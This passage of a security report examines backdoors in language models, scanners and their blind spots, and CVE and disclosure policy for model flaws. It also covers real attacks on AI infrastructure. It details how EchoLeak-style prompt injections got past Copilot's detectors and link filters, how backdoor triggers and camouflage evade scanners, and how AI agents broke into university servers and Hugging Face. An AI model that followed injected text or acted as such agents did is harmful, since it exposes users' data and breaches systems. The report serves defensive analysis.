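| Scrambled circuit, Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks and language models that the developer has scrambled | No, if the scrambling is secure |
| Signal under noise, Choudhary and colleagues | Finished image classifiers | No, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Altered first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Hardly, whatever the computing power |

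AI has recently cast doubt on some cryptographic assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The signature backdoor works with essentially any secure signature scheme, so its maker could choose one from those standards.

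The lattice assumption has also held up so far. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra structure, but its other results strengthened the case for lattices without that structure. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on general lattices, which don't need it.

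If these assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can detect every possible backdoor. This does not show that poisoned web pages are undetectable, because all five constructions require control over the training or the finished weights, which someone who posts comments online lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet their standard for undetectability, because existing methods can find statistical traces of them.

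### What backdoor scanners find

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft's backdoor scanner for language models found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies between requests.

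With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20%. Even a much lower rate would cause trouble on a site that shares models. Suppose ten of 10,000 models have backdoors, and a scanner finds 88% of them and flags 1% of clean models. It would find about nine backdoors and raise 100 false alarms.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. The scanner flagged every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models because their developers had used a quarter of the usual learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model among 50 suspects. However, a false-alarm rate estimated from six clean models is even less reliable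 than one estimated from 13.

The researchers also tried to camouflage the backdoors, which did not lower the scanner's scores. But the camouflage did not alter layers 6 to 8, which gave the strongest signal. An attacker who had studied the scanner would camouflage those layers first. The scanner also checks only the changes made by fine-tuning, so it might miss a backdoor already in the original model.

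Other tools can help an investigator guess a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. The tool's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would point an investigator toward the trigger.

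Scanners do worst against backdoors designed to evade detection. Choudhary and colleagues tested three existing scanners on their image classifiers and measured how much more often each flagged backdoored models than clean ones. The average difference was 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A scanner with that score might flag 56% of backdoored models and 44% of clean ones. Scanning is therefore worthwhile against known, simple backdoors, but a clean result does not rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled attacker.

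### Combinations with software flaws

A backdoor can make an ordinary software flaw easier to reach, and a software flaw can help an attacker plant a backdoor.

| Combination | What could happen to the email assistant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger leads the model to call a vulnerable tool | An email with the trigger makes the model send the file-search tool a search term that the tool runs as a command | Researchers have demonstrated triggered tool calls; the vulnerable tool is a proposed addition |
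| A dataset runs code when someone loads it | The firm downloads a dataset for fine-tuning, and opening the file gives an attacker control of the machine | Observed with model files; proposed for datasets, some of which use the same format |
| A model trained on bad code writes new flaws | The firm asks the model to write a new tool, and the model leaves out a security check | Demonstrated in the laboratory |
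| A break-in gives access to training data | An attacker takes over the inference server and alters saved emails that the firm uses for fine-tuning | Proposed; researchers have demonstrated the two halves separately |

The strongest laboratory evidence comes from *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), in which researchers planted backdoors in three models with 7 to 20 billion weights. Certain combinations of ordinary words then made the models leak a user's data through tool calls. These triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every test, and those of two or three words went off by accident on at most 0.3% of ordinary requests. At 10,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to 30 accidental leaks, which might expose the backdoor.

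If the model could also call a vulnerable tool, the attacker could do more than the tool's designer intended. One reviewer might consider the flaw in the file-search tool minor because only the firm's own model can call it, while another might approve the model because it passes every test. They would see the danger only if they considered the model and the tool together. A filter for hostile instructions might not help, because the email needs to contain only the trigger.

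Flaws in code written by a model are easier to deal with in one respect, because reviewers and fuzzers can look for them in the program. This is true even if the model was covertly poisoned, as earlier researchers did with models that suggest code. Hu and colleagues consider it an open question whether poisoned web text could plant subtle flaws tailored to each program, and whether such a backdoor would survive later training. A weaker form of the problem needs no attacker, since models can copy mistakes already in public code.

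If a break-in reaches the training data, the damage could outlast the flaw that allowed it. Poisoned emails take effect only when the firm next fine-tunes its model, perhaps months after it has patched the server. The patch would keep the attacker out, but it would not remove the poisoned emails or the backdoor they later put in the weights. Checking the model file's hash would not reveal the backdoor if the firm recorded the hash after the fine-tuning, because the recorded hash would match the poisoned model.

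## Whether a flaw in a model can be named, reported and fixed

A zero-day in ordinary software usually ends when someone reports the flaw, it gets a CVE entry, and the developers publish a fix. LMCache users, for example, had a fixed version within nine days of JFrog's announcement. With AI models, however, many companies don't accept reports of flaws, specialists disagree about whether those flaws belong in the CVE catalogue, and a fix may block little more than the reported inputs.

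### NVIDIA's case against CVE entries for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that nearly every flaw people want to record against a model belongs somewhere else. Some are in the software that loads or serves the weights, such as code that lets a pickle file run a program. Tampered weights and poisoned datasets are supply-chain problems, which NVIDIA would track by other means. The rest, such as a tendency to repeat training data or a susceptibility to jailbreaks, are statistical properties of models, and the application has to guard against them. NVIDIA compares this to a website that lets strangers query its database too freely, where the flaw is in the website because the database works as designed.

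NVIDIA proposes two tests for a CVE entry:

- Has the model failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that breaks a security property?
- Is the problem particular to this model, so that an entry would help users to find and fix it?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases. Its one exception is deliberate poisoning, because a backdoored model is a specific file with a fault that others can reproduce. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where the data and weights came from.

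If a model's intended job is only to calculate probable tokens, hardly any model could count as flawed. It does that job correctly even when an email assistant built on it sends a confidential file to a thief. Log4j also did what its code told it to do, yet Log4Shell counted as a flaw.

The second test is more persuasive. Users would learn nothing from an entry that a model can be jailbroken, because it would apply to every model. But some weaknesses don't affect every model. Using the same collection of techniques, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and none in Claude Fable 5, which could help a customer choose between them.

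### What would happen if models had entries

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) worked through the opposite policy as a thought experiment in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. They were at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT/CC can assign CVE identifiers.

CERT/CC had published a note warning that attackers can make a classifier give whatever label they want if it was trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's weights. Spring and colleagues first applied the CVE rules of the time to this flaw and concluded that it qualified for an identifier. Since nobody knew a secure way to use the method, under those rules a single identifier had to cover every system trained with it. The usual severity formula gave the flaw 10 out of 10, because the score had to reflect the worst plausible use, such as in a self-driving car that could crash.

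Several of CERT/CC's analysts still thought the note described a category of weakness, like "buffer overflow", rather than a vulnerability. Gradient descent has no owner who could be responsible for fixing it. Many organisations also require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE entry, but the only known remedy here was to add layers of protection around the model.

The second half of the thought experiment concerned particular trained models. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular systems for detecting people in pictures. An entry for those models could give specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that works in infrared is harder to make than a printed shirt. But every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have had an open entry for an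 unknown length of time. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred entries a year, which is few for a catalogue that has gained over 100,000 in 2026.

They did not settle on a recommendation, but one of their comparisons weakens NVIDIA's second test. If two web browsers both have a buffer overflow, each gets its own entry because each needs its own fix. Likewise, a weakness common to all models could still need a separate fix in each.

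Apple's CVE-2019-8760 may be a precedent for naming, reporting and fixing a flaw in a model. It concerned Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner. Apple wrote that it had fixed the flaw by improving Face ID's machine-learning models, but gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the fix was.

The CVE Program's current rules, in effect since 25 August 2026, can cover model flaws. An organisation that assigns identifiers may not base its decision solely on whether a product uses AI. It should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards assigning one when it can't decide. But getting past an inherently imperfect detector doesn't normally count as a vulnerability. A jailbreak that gets past a filter would therefore usually get no identifier, but an attack that gets past the same filter and steals email could. The rules also permit identifiers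 for products that someone has modified to add a backdoor, which fits NVIDIA's exception.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot resembles the email assistant, in that it searches an employee's mail and files to answer questions. In 2025 researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a stranger could make it leak what it had read by sending the employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. It was enough to ask Copilot a question later that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the attack got past four protections:

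- Microsoft's detector for prompt injection missed the email because its instructions seemed to be meant for a human reader.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- The chat window loaded images automatically, but only from approved sites. One of those, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address it was given, so stolen data could leave as part of an image's address.
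- Copilot's references to its sources could have exposed the email, but the hostile instructions told it to leave that one out.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed the flaw publicly in June. Microsoft found no sign that attackers had used it.

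The flaw's CVE entry, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), describes it as "Ai command injection" in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The entry gives no version number and doesn't name the model, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4. A firm with its own GPT-4 assistant could not have learned from the entry whether that assistant had a similar problem.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3, but the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Much of the gap comes from one setting in the scoring formula, which records whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft judged that it did, and the database's analysts disagreed. That judgment depends on where one thinks the component ends.

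Reddy and Gujral describe two changes that Microsoft reportedly made to Copilot. It now strips certain links and images from outside content, and customers can keep outside messages away from it in some contexts. Both change the application, not GPT-4. The changes support NVIDIA's view that the application is where someone can act, but they left the underlying weakness in place, and similar flaws appeared in Copilot before and after EchoLeak.

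| Flaw | Dates | How hostile text reached Copilot | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Copilot flaw | Found February 2024, fixed July 2024 | An email | A link that the employee had to click |
| EchoLeak | Reported January 2025, fixed May 2025 | An email | An image fetched through Microsoft Teams |
| SearchLeak | Published June 2026, after the fix | A Microsoft link that the employee had to click | An image fetched through Bing |

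The 2024 case comes from *Trust No AI* (2024). The latest comes from Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes one AI-specific flaw combined with two familiar web flaws. Copilot's safeguard should have made the image harmless, but it took effect only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already loaded the image.

Reprompt, a flaw patched in January 2026, affected a different version of Copilot, for personal use, so The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* goes too far when it includes Reprompt in a series of attacks that each defeated the protections added after the last. EchoLeak and SearchLeak do share a structure, in which the model follows a stranger's text and a trusted Microsoft service carries the data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's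 research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in any of the victim's own logs.

### What vendors accept as a report

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

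Among the policies that mentioned AI, acceptance depended heavily on how they described the flaw. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, as did ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection. Only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted false statements by the model. These numbers are small. A policy that doesn't mention AI may also still cover it. The code editor Cursor, for example, has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI.

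Someone who finds that a hostile email makes the assistant send out a file would therefore often have somewhere to report it, but someone who gets the same model to explain how to make a weapon often would not. One reason Google gives is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true in the usual sense of computer security, since no other customer loses data, but it leaves out the people the weapon might harm.

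Vendors also cited the difficulty of repair. OpenAI wrote that model safety issues are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google wrote that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that people cannot consistently reproduce. Rewards were less of an obstacle where vendors offered them. Of 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

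### How a model repair differs from a patch

If someone reports an email that makes the assistant send files away, the firm and the model's developer can respond in several ways, but none works quite like a code patch.

| Repair | What changes | How to check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Known lines of code | Read the lines and run the attack again | A related flaw remains, or another feature breaks |
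| Further training | Possibly every weight | Try many versions of the attack, many times each | Rewordings still work, or other answers get worse |
| Filter | A separate detector, with the model unchanged | Count missed attacks and blocked harmless requests | New wordings get through, or useful requests do not |
| Restriction | What the model may read or do | Test the ordinary code that enforces it | Users lose a feature |

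To repair the model by further training, the developer collects hostile emails like the reported one, pairs each with the correct response, and trains the model on the pairs. This lowers the probability of the bad response to those emails. But the same weights also produce the assistant's other answers, so the developer has to check those too. If the repair spoils one ordinary answer in 1,000, a test of 500 ordinary requests has a 61% chance of missing the damage (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

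Code patches can also fail. Log4j needed three more upgrades after its first fix, and CVE rules allow a new identifier for the vulnerability that remains after an incomplete fix. But a reviewer can establish that a check in code covers inputs nobody has tried, whereas a model that resists 1,000 versions of an email may still follow the instructions in the next one.

### Whether repairs carry over to new attacks

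Barton-Cooper, who manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, are more optimistic than most vendors. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once someone reports it, and that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They give no figures, but other researchers have measured something similar.

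In 2024 Peng and colleagues, including Anthropic researchers, trained a filter on one example of each of several jailbreak strategies and on many similar attacks that a model generated from those examples. Attacks using the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and variants that were not in the training data succeeded less than 1/15 as often. If 60% of attacks had worked at first, less than 0.25% of the known kind and less than 4% of the variants would still work. The fix therefore carried over to new variants, but much less completely, even though the people who made them had not studied the filter.

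Anthropic published a larger test in early 2025, using filters trained from written rules about what to block. The filters cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, which would be 38,000 a day for a service that gets 10 million. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and four people got through all eight levels of the challenge within days.

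Repairing a model's flaws in one area may do little for its flaws in others, as FAR.AI's tests of successive Grok versions suggest. Attackers who adapt to a defence have also broken most published defences that looked strong against a fixed set of attacks.

OpenAI's statement is therefore compatible with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's. A developer can often quickly stop a reported jailbreak and many close variants. Nobody has shown a fix that ends jailbreaks or prompt injection as a class, the way parameterised queries do for SQL injection, and an unknown number of zero-days remain after each fix.

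### Weights that people have already downloaded

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, as Microsoft did when it repaired Copilot. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version and delete the old one from its site, but this doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded, which work without the developer's help.

Spring and colleagues noted that people keep using released models for years, and that it is hard to track all the versions derived from one. The firm with the email assistant has such a version if it fine-tuned the model on its own emails. The developer's repaired weights would lack that training, so the firm would have to repeat the fine-tuning and then check that this had not undone the repair.

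Like released model weights, old copies of Log4j can't be recalled, but their owners are the potential victims of the flaw and so have a reason to install the fix. A firm using an open-weight model has the same reason to install a fix for prompt injection, since it doesn't want to lose its files. With a jailbreak, the person who has the weights may be the attacker, who can keep the old version or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Fixing one jailbreak in an open-weight model therefore gives little protection against misuse by someone determined.

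### A proposal for reporting jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the bigger obstacle for models run by their developers is getting the report to someone who will act on it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a method and no assurance that anyone will respond.

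OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that concern biological, chemical and similar weapons. But researchers must apply to take part and sign agreements that can bar them from discussing a flaw even after it is fixed. It is also unclear from the agreements whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies grade the reports themselves, by criteria they don't publish, although they have a commercial interest in finding few serious flaws.

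Anthropic handles cyberattack jailbreaks differently. After the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a reporting channel that pays nothing for reports but requires no secrecy agreement. Researchers can tell other vendors what they found, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their secrecy agreements, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year round and share data on jailbreaks with each other. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected developer at once and allow a limited time for repairs before publication. FLARE-AI, a tool from researchers at several US universities, is a first step and has sent reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process since July 2026.

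Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so it has an interest in outside testing being valued. The proposal would still help settle the factual dispute, because the clearinghouse would publish how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak. Those figures would be more useful if the clearinghouse also retested each fix a month later with new wordings of the jailbreak. Reports alone won't produce fixes, as the backlog of ordinary software flaws shows. A developer may also fear that a written record of a known danger will count against it in court.

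### Duties under European law

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some flaws since 11 September 2026. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

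The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and makes no exception for AI. If a company sold the email assistant in the EU and criminals used prompt injection to steal its customers' files, the duty would probably apply. It would not have applied to EchoLeak, because nobody found any malicious use, and it would not apply to a jailbreak that a researcher discovered in good faith.

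It is less clear whether the Act covers a model by itself, because the Act defines software as computer code and a model is a file of learned numbers. It also exempts models that developers release free of charge and outside any commercial activity. A separate law, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these by the harm done, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a dangerous jailbreak that has not yet caused such harm might not qualify.

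From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to an assessment of their risks. A seller can meet that rule for LMCache by installing the repaired version. If regulators decided that a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection was such a vulnerability, the seller of an assistant that reads strangers' email could not remove it. The seller would have to show that the rest of the product kept the vulnerability from being exploitable.

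## Which flaws attackers have used

How much a seller needs such protection depends partly on which weaknesses criminals use. If the software view is right, they will mostly use ordinary weaknesses, such as missing logins and stolen keys. In 2026, attacks on AI products became common enough to test that prediction.

| Attack in 2026 | Weakness | Public before the attack? | What attackers got or could get |
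|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateways, April | SQL injection | Yes, for days | Access to the gateway's database |
| LiteLLM gateways, reported by Microsoft in August | Command injection and a second flaw | Unclear | Access keys and computing power |
| LiteLLM's release process, October | A leaked key that nobody had cancelled | Not a software flaw | Users' cloud credentials |
| Langflow, March | Code injection | Yes, for under 20 hours | Keys and credentials |
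| MLflow, August | A server that strangers could use to reach an internal network | Unclear | Cloud credentials and other secrets |
| MONAI Label, September | Files written outside their proper folder | No | Control of a server |

None of these attacks depended on a model's weights. The weaknesses were in the software around the models, or in how people handled keys.

### LiteLLM

A LiteLLM gateway routes a firm's requests to models and stores the firm's access keys for the model providers, so an attacker who controls the gateway can use the models at the firm's expense.

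The April flaw was in the code that checks a caller's key to decide who may use the models. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that this code did not pass the key to the database as a parameter. This was SQL injection, the old mistake that David C contrasts with prompt injection.

In August, Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026) described in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* how attackers broke into LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials, secured lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* identifies the two flaws they used. One was a command injection, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities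 to KEV*. Mining needs only computing power, so the attackers could have used any other server for it.

Attackers can get into some LiteLLM gateways without knowing of any flaw. The security firm Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 gateways on the internet accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026).

LiteLLM's developers traced the October attack to a file they had accidentally published in May, which contained the master key to an internal tool. They removed the file but left the key valid. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attacker used the key to take control of the project's code and release a version that stole credentials. That version was available for about two hours, and Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Within four and a half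 hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models those credentials could reach. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that malicious releases earlier in the year may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

### Langflow and MLflow

People use Langflow to build AI agents with little programming. Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited. By mid-August 2026, it knew of 12. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by VulnCheck researchers Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists them with dates. On 30 August, attackers began exploiting another flaw to search Langflow servers for OpenAI and Amazon keys, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026).

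Attacks on one of the 12 began within 20 hours of its disclosure. VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* cites the security firm Sysdig as saying that these attackers took keys and credentials. A firm that installs updates weekly would probably have been too late, even though the flaw was already public.

VulnCheck also put vulnerable copies of Langflow on the internet as decoys. One intruder installed a program to collect credentials. Another got in on 22 April 2026 through a flaw that attackers had been using for a year, and was mining cryptocurrency by the end of May. Altogether, VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts using three of the flaws. Because the targets were decoys, the figure measures attackers' interest, not the number of victims.

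A flaw in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, let attackers without a login make the server send requests, including to internal systems that outsiders cannot normally reach. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* that the flaw affected versions before 3.15.0 and that CISA had added it to the catalogue by 20 August. Arghire (2026) reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attackers used it to steal credentials and other secrets. It is unclear whether they started before a fix was available.

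### Confirmed zero-days

The clearest zero-day among these cases was in MONAI Label, an open-source application for medical images. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. An attacker with suspected links to China gave AI agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to gain control of the machines. The agents found and exploited the unknown flaw in about 11 minutes, according to an Amazon security executive, and later took full control of the server. The attacker then directed them to a second university that ran the same software. The agents also tried to guess their way into two other systems but failed.

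OpenAI's agents also used a previously unknown flaw, in a package repository, during the July 2026 incident in which they broke into Hugging Face.

Both were flaws in ordinary software. One reason to worry less about zero-days was that finding them took skilled people a long time, and the MONAI Label case weakens that reason. If agents can find one in minutes, attackers have less reason to limit themselves to published flaws, and obscure programs that few people have reviewed become more attractive targets.

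Most known attacks still use published flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that 23.43% of the 495 flaws added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in that half-year had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE entries appeared. This figure only approximates the share of zero-days. It may include flaws that developers had fixed before the CVE entry appeared, which might not have been zero-days, and it may miss zero-days for which the first evidence of an attack emerged long after the attack itself.

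### Counting AI products in the catalogues

Of the 495 flaws VulnCheck counted, 28 (5.7%) were in AI products, including LiteLLM, Langflow, MLflow and Ollama. VulnCheck describes these products as tools for building models, spreading work across machines, routing requests, running agents and automating workflows. A third of the 495 were in systems for managing websites. There are far more websites than AI servers, so judging which is safer would require the number of installations of each.

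CISA's catalogue has no label for AI, so we can only give a minimum count of the AI flaws in it. It includes six of the 12 Langflow flaws in VulnCheck's list, the MLflow flaw and the MONAI Label flaw. It also includes at least three LiteLLM flaws, one of which CISA added on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). That makes at least 11 AI flaws, ten of them added in 2026. These 11 are a small part of CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which already had 1,414 entries in September 2025.

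A full count would also need a rule for components that AI programs share with other software. On 2 September CISA added a flaw in one of these, the web framework Starlette, to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Counting flaws in all such components would make the AI total much larger without identifying any weakness particular to AI.

### AI servers open to the internet

In September 2026, Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where AI software answers requests) that anyone could reach over the internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check at the web connection.

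Mysterium sells VPN services for protecting connections, so it benefits from publicity about exposed systems. Its total is also hard to reconcile with Cyera's estimate of 300,000 exposed servers for Ollama alone, which is eight times larger. The two companies presumably searched differently or counted different things. An endpoint without a gate may still require a key for anything useful, and some endpoints may be researchers' decoys. The count is reasonable evidence that many operators leave AI software where strangers can reach it, but it doesn't show how many of those operators an attacker could harm.

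### Malicious prompt injection and data poisoning

Attackers use prompt injection outside research, though the public evidence is much thinner. *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Wiz's decoys recorded it alongside credential theft and cryptomining. The decoys included MCP servers, which connect models to tools. An attempt against a decoy shows that someone is trying the method, but not that it has worked on a real victim.

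A case involving the coding assistant Cline comes closer. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan showed that a stranger could obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline by writing instructions into a bug report, which the project's AI helper would then follow. Eight days later somebody published an unauthorised version that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, which is not itself malicious software. Users downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times. The security firm Snyk concluded that the attacker had exploited the weakness Khan described, which was therefore public by the time of the release. That weakness involved both a model that followed a stranger's instructions and an automated system that let the model's actions affect too much.

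People have also tried prompt injection for smaller gains. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research preprints containing hidden instructions for any AI reviewer to judge them favourably. This is nearly the same as David C's example of the job applicant's CV. The finding proves intent, but not that any reviewer's model followed the instructions.

These cases are few, although researchers often report prompt injection flaws, as they did with EchoLeak and in many of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied. Attackers may rarely need prompt injection, or they may use it without anyone noticing.

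Confirmed cases of data poisoning go back further in spam filters. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn from the reports. Google could see this because it received the reports and ran the filter. A firm that downloads a finished language model has neither advantage, and nobody knows how many such models contain a criminal's backdoor.

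### What the record leaves out

A conventional break-in often leaves new files, unfamiliar programs or connections to strange addresses. If a hostile email makes an AI assistant send out a file, the log may show only that an authorised program read a file and sent a message, as it normally does. Investigators would need the text that the model had read, which the firm may have deleted or never kept. A backdoor leaves even less evidence, because its trigger can look like an ordinary phrase.

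Traces of conventional attacks can disappear too. On 10 June the cryptocurrency miner on VulnCheck's decoy switched off the machine's audit logging. Reiter and colleagues could still list later events because they were studying the machine, but an ordinary owner might have had no record of those events.

The catalogues' rules add a second bias. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. A model's general susceptibility to prompt injection usually has no identifier and no such remedy, so it would stay out of the catalogue no matter how often criminals used it. A specific flaw in a product built on the model could qualify.

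The record also depends on who is monitoring for attacks. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against its own decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Patchstack, which specialises in the website software WordPress, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495, compared with 19 for CISA. VulnCheck links an increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack and similar firms assigning more CVE entries to WordPress add-ons, so part of the increase may reflect better recording. Nobody monitors language models for successful manipulation on a comparable scale.

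Even a large imbalance in the published cases could be misleading. Suppose investigators detect and publish 20% of break-ins through software but only 1% of thefts through a manipulated model. If they had published 28 break-ins and one theft, the real totals would be about 140 and 100. These rates are invented and the true ones are unknown, so we can't tell from the published cases how often attackers choose each route. The cases do show that ordinary flaws and stolen keys cause serious losses, which is reason enough for a firm that has neglected its servers to patch them first.

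### Reporting that would correct it

Incident reports would be more useful if they gave the dates of the first known attack, the flaw's public disclosure and the fix. Readers could then tell zero-days from late patching. For MLflow and the LiteLLM attacks that Microsoft described, these dates would show whether attackers exploited the flaws before they were disclosed.

Reports should also allow more than one cause. If an attacker steals a file through the email assistant, the report can then record both that the model followed hostile text and that the program had too much access.

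To reconstruct such a case, a firm needs a protected log of the text its model read, the source of each piece, and the tool calls that followed. Emails contain private information, so the firm would have to restrict access to the log and delete it after a set time. For suspected poisoning, it should also keep a copy of the weights and any fine-tuning data, because a later update could destroy the evidence.

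Researchers could measure hidden prompt injection with decoys, such as an email assistant that can read a file containing a fake key. They could put a different fake key elsewhere on the server, where the assistant cannot read it. If attackers repeatedly tried only the first key, they would probably have gotten it through the assistant. If they tried both, they would more likely have broken into the server.

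Firms could estimate their detection rates by staging harmless attacks without warning the staff who investigate incidents. If those staff caught 18 of 20 staged server break-ins but only 2 of 20 prompt injections, the firm would know that a lack of recorded prompt injections was weak evidence that none had occurred. Publishing these rates alongside incident counts would let others correct for the difference in detection.

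## Whether damage can be limited when flaws cannot be listed

Even if a firm doesn't know how often attackers mislead its assistant, it can still limit what a misled assistant is able to do. The simplest way is to give a model handling someone's text only that person's privileges, a rule David C takes from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

### The privilege rule applied to the email assistant

A stranger can read the firm's public website but can't send mail in an employee's name, so the rule divides the assistant's functions as follows:

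| Function | After the model reads a stranger's email |
|---|---|
| Summarise or translate the email | Allowed |
| Draft an answer from the public price list | Allowed |
| Search the firm's files or the employee's other mail | Blocked |
| Send a message | Blocked, though the employee can send the draft |

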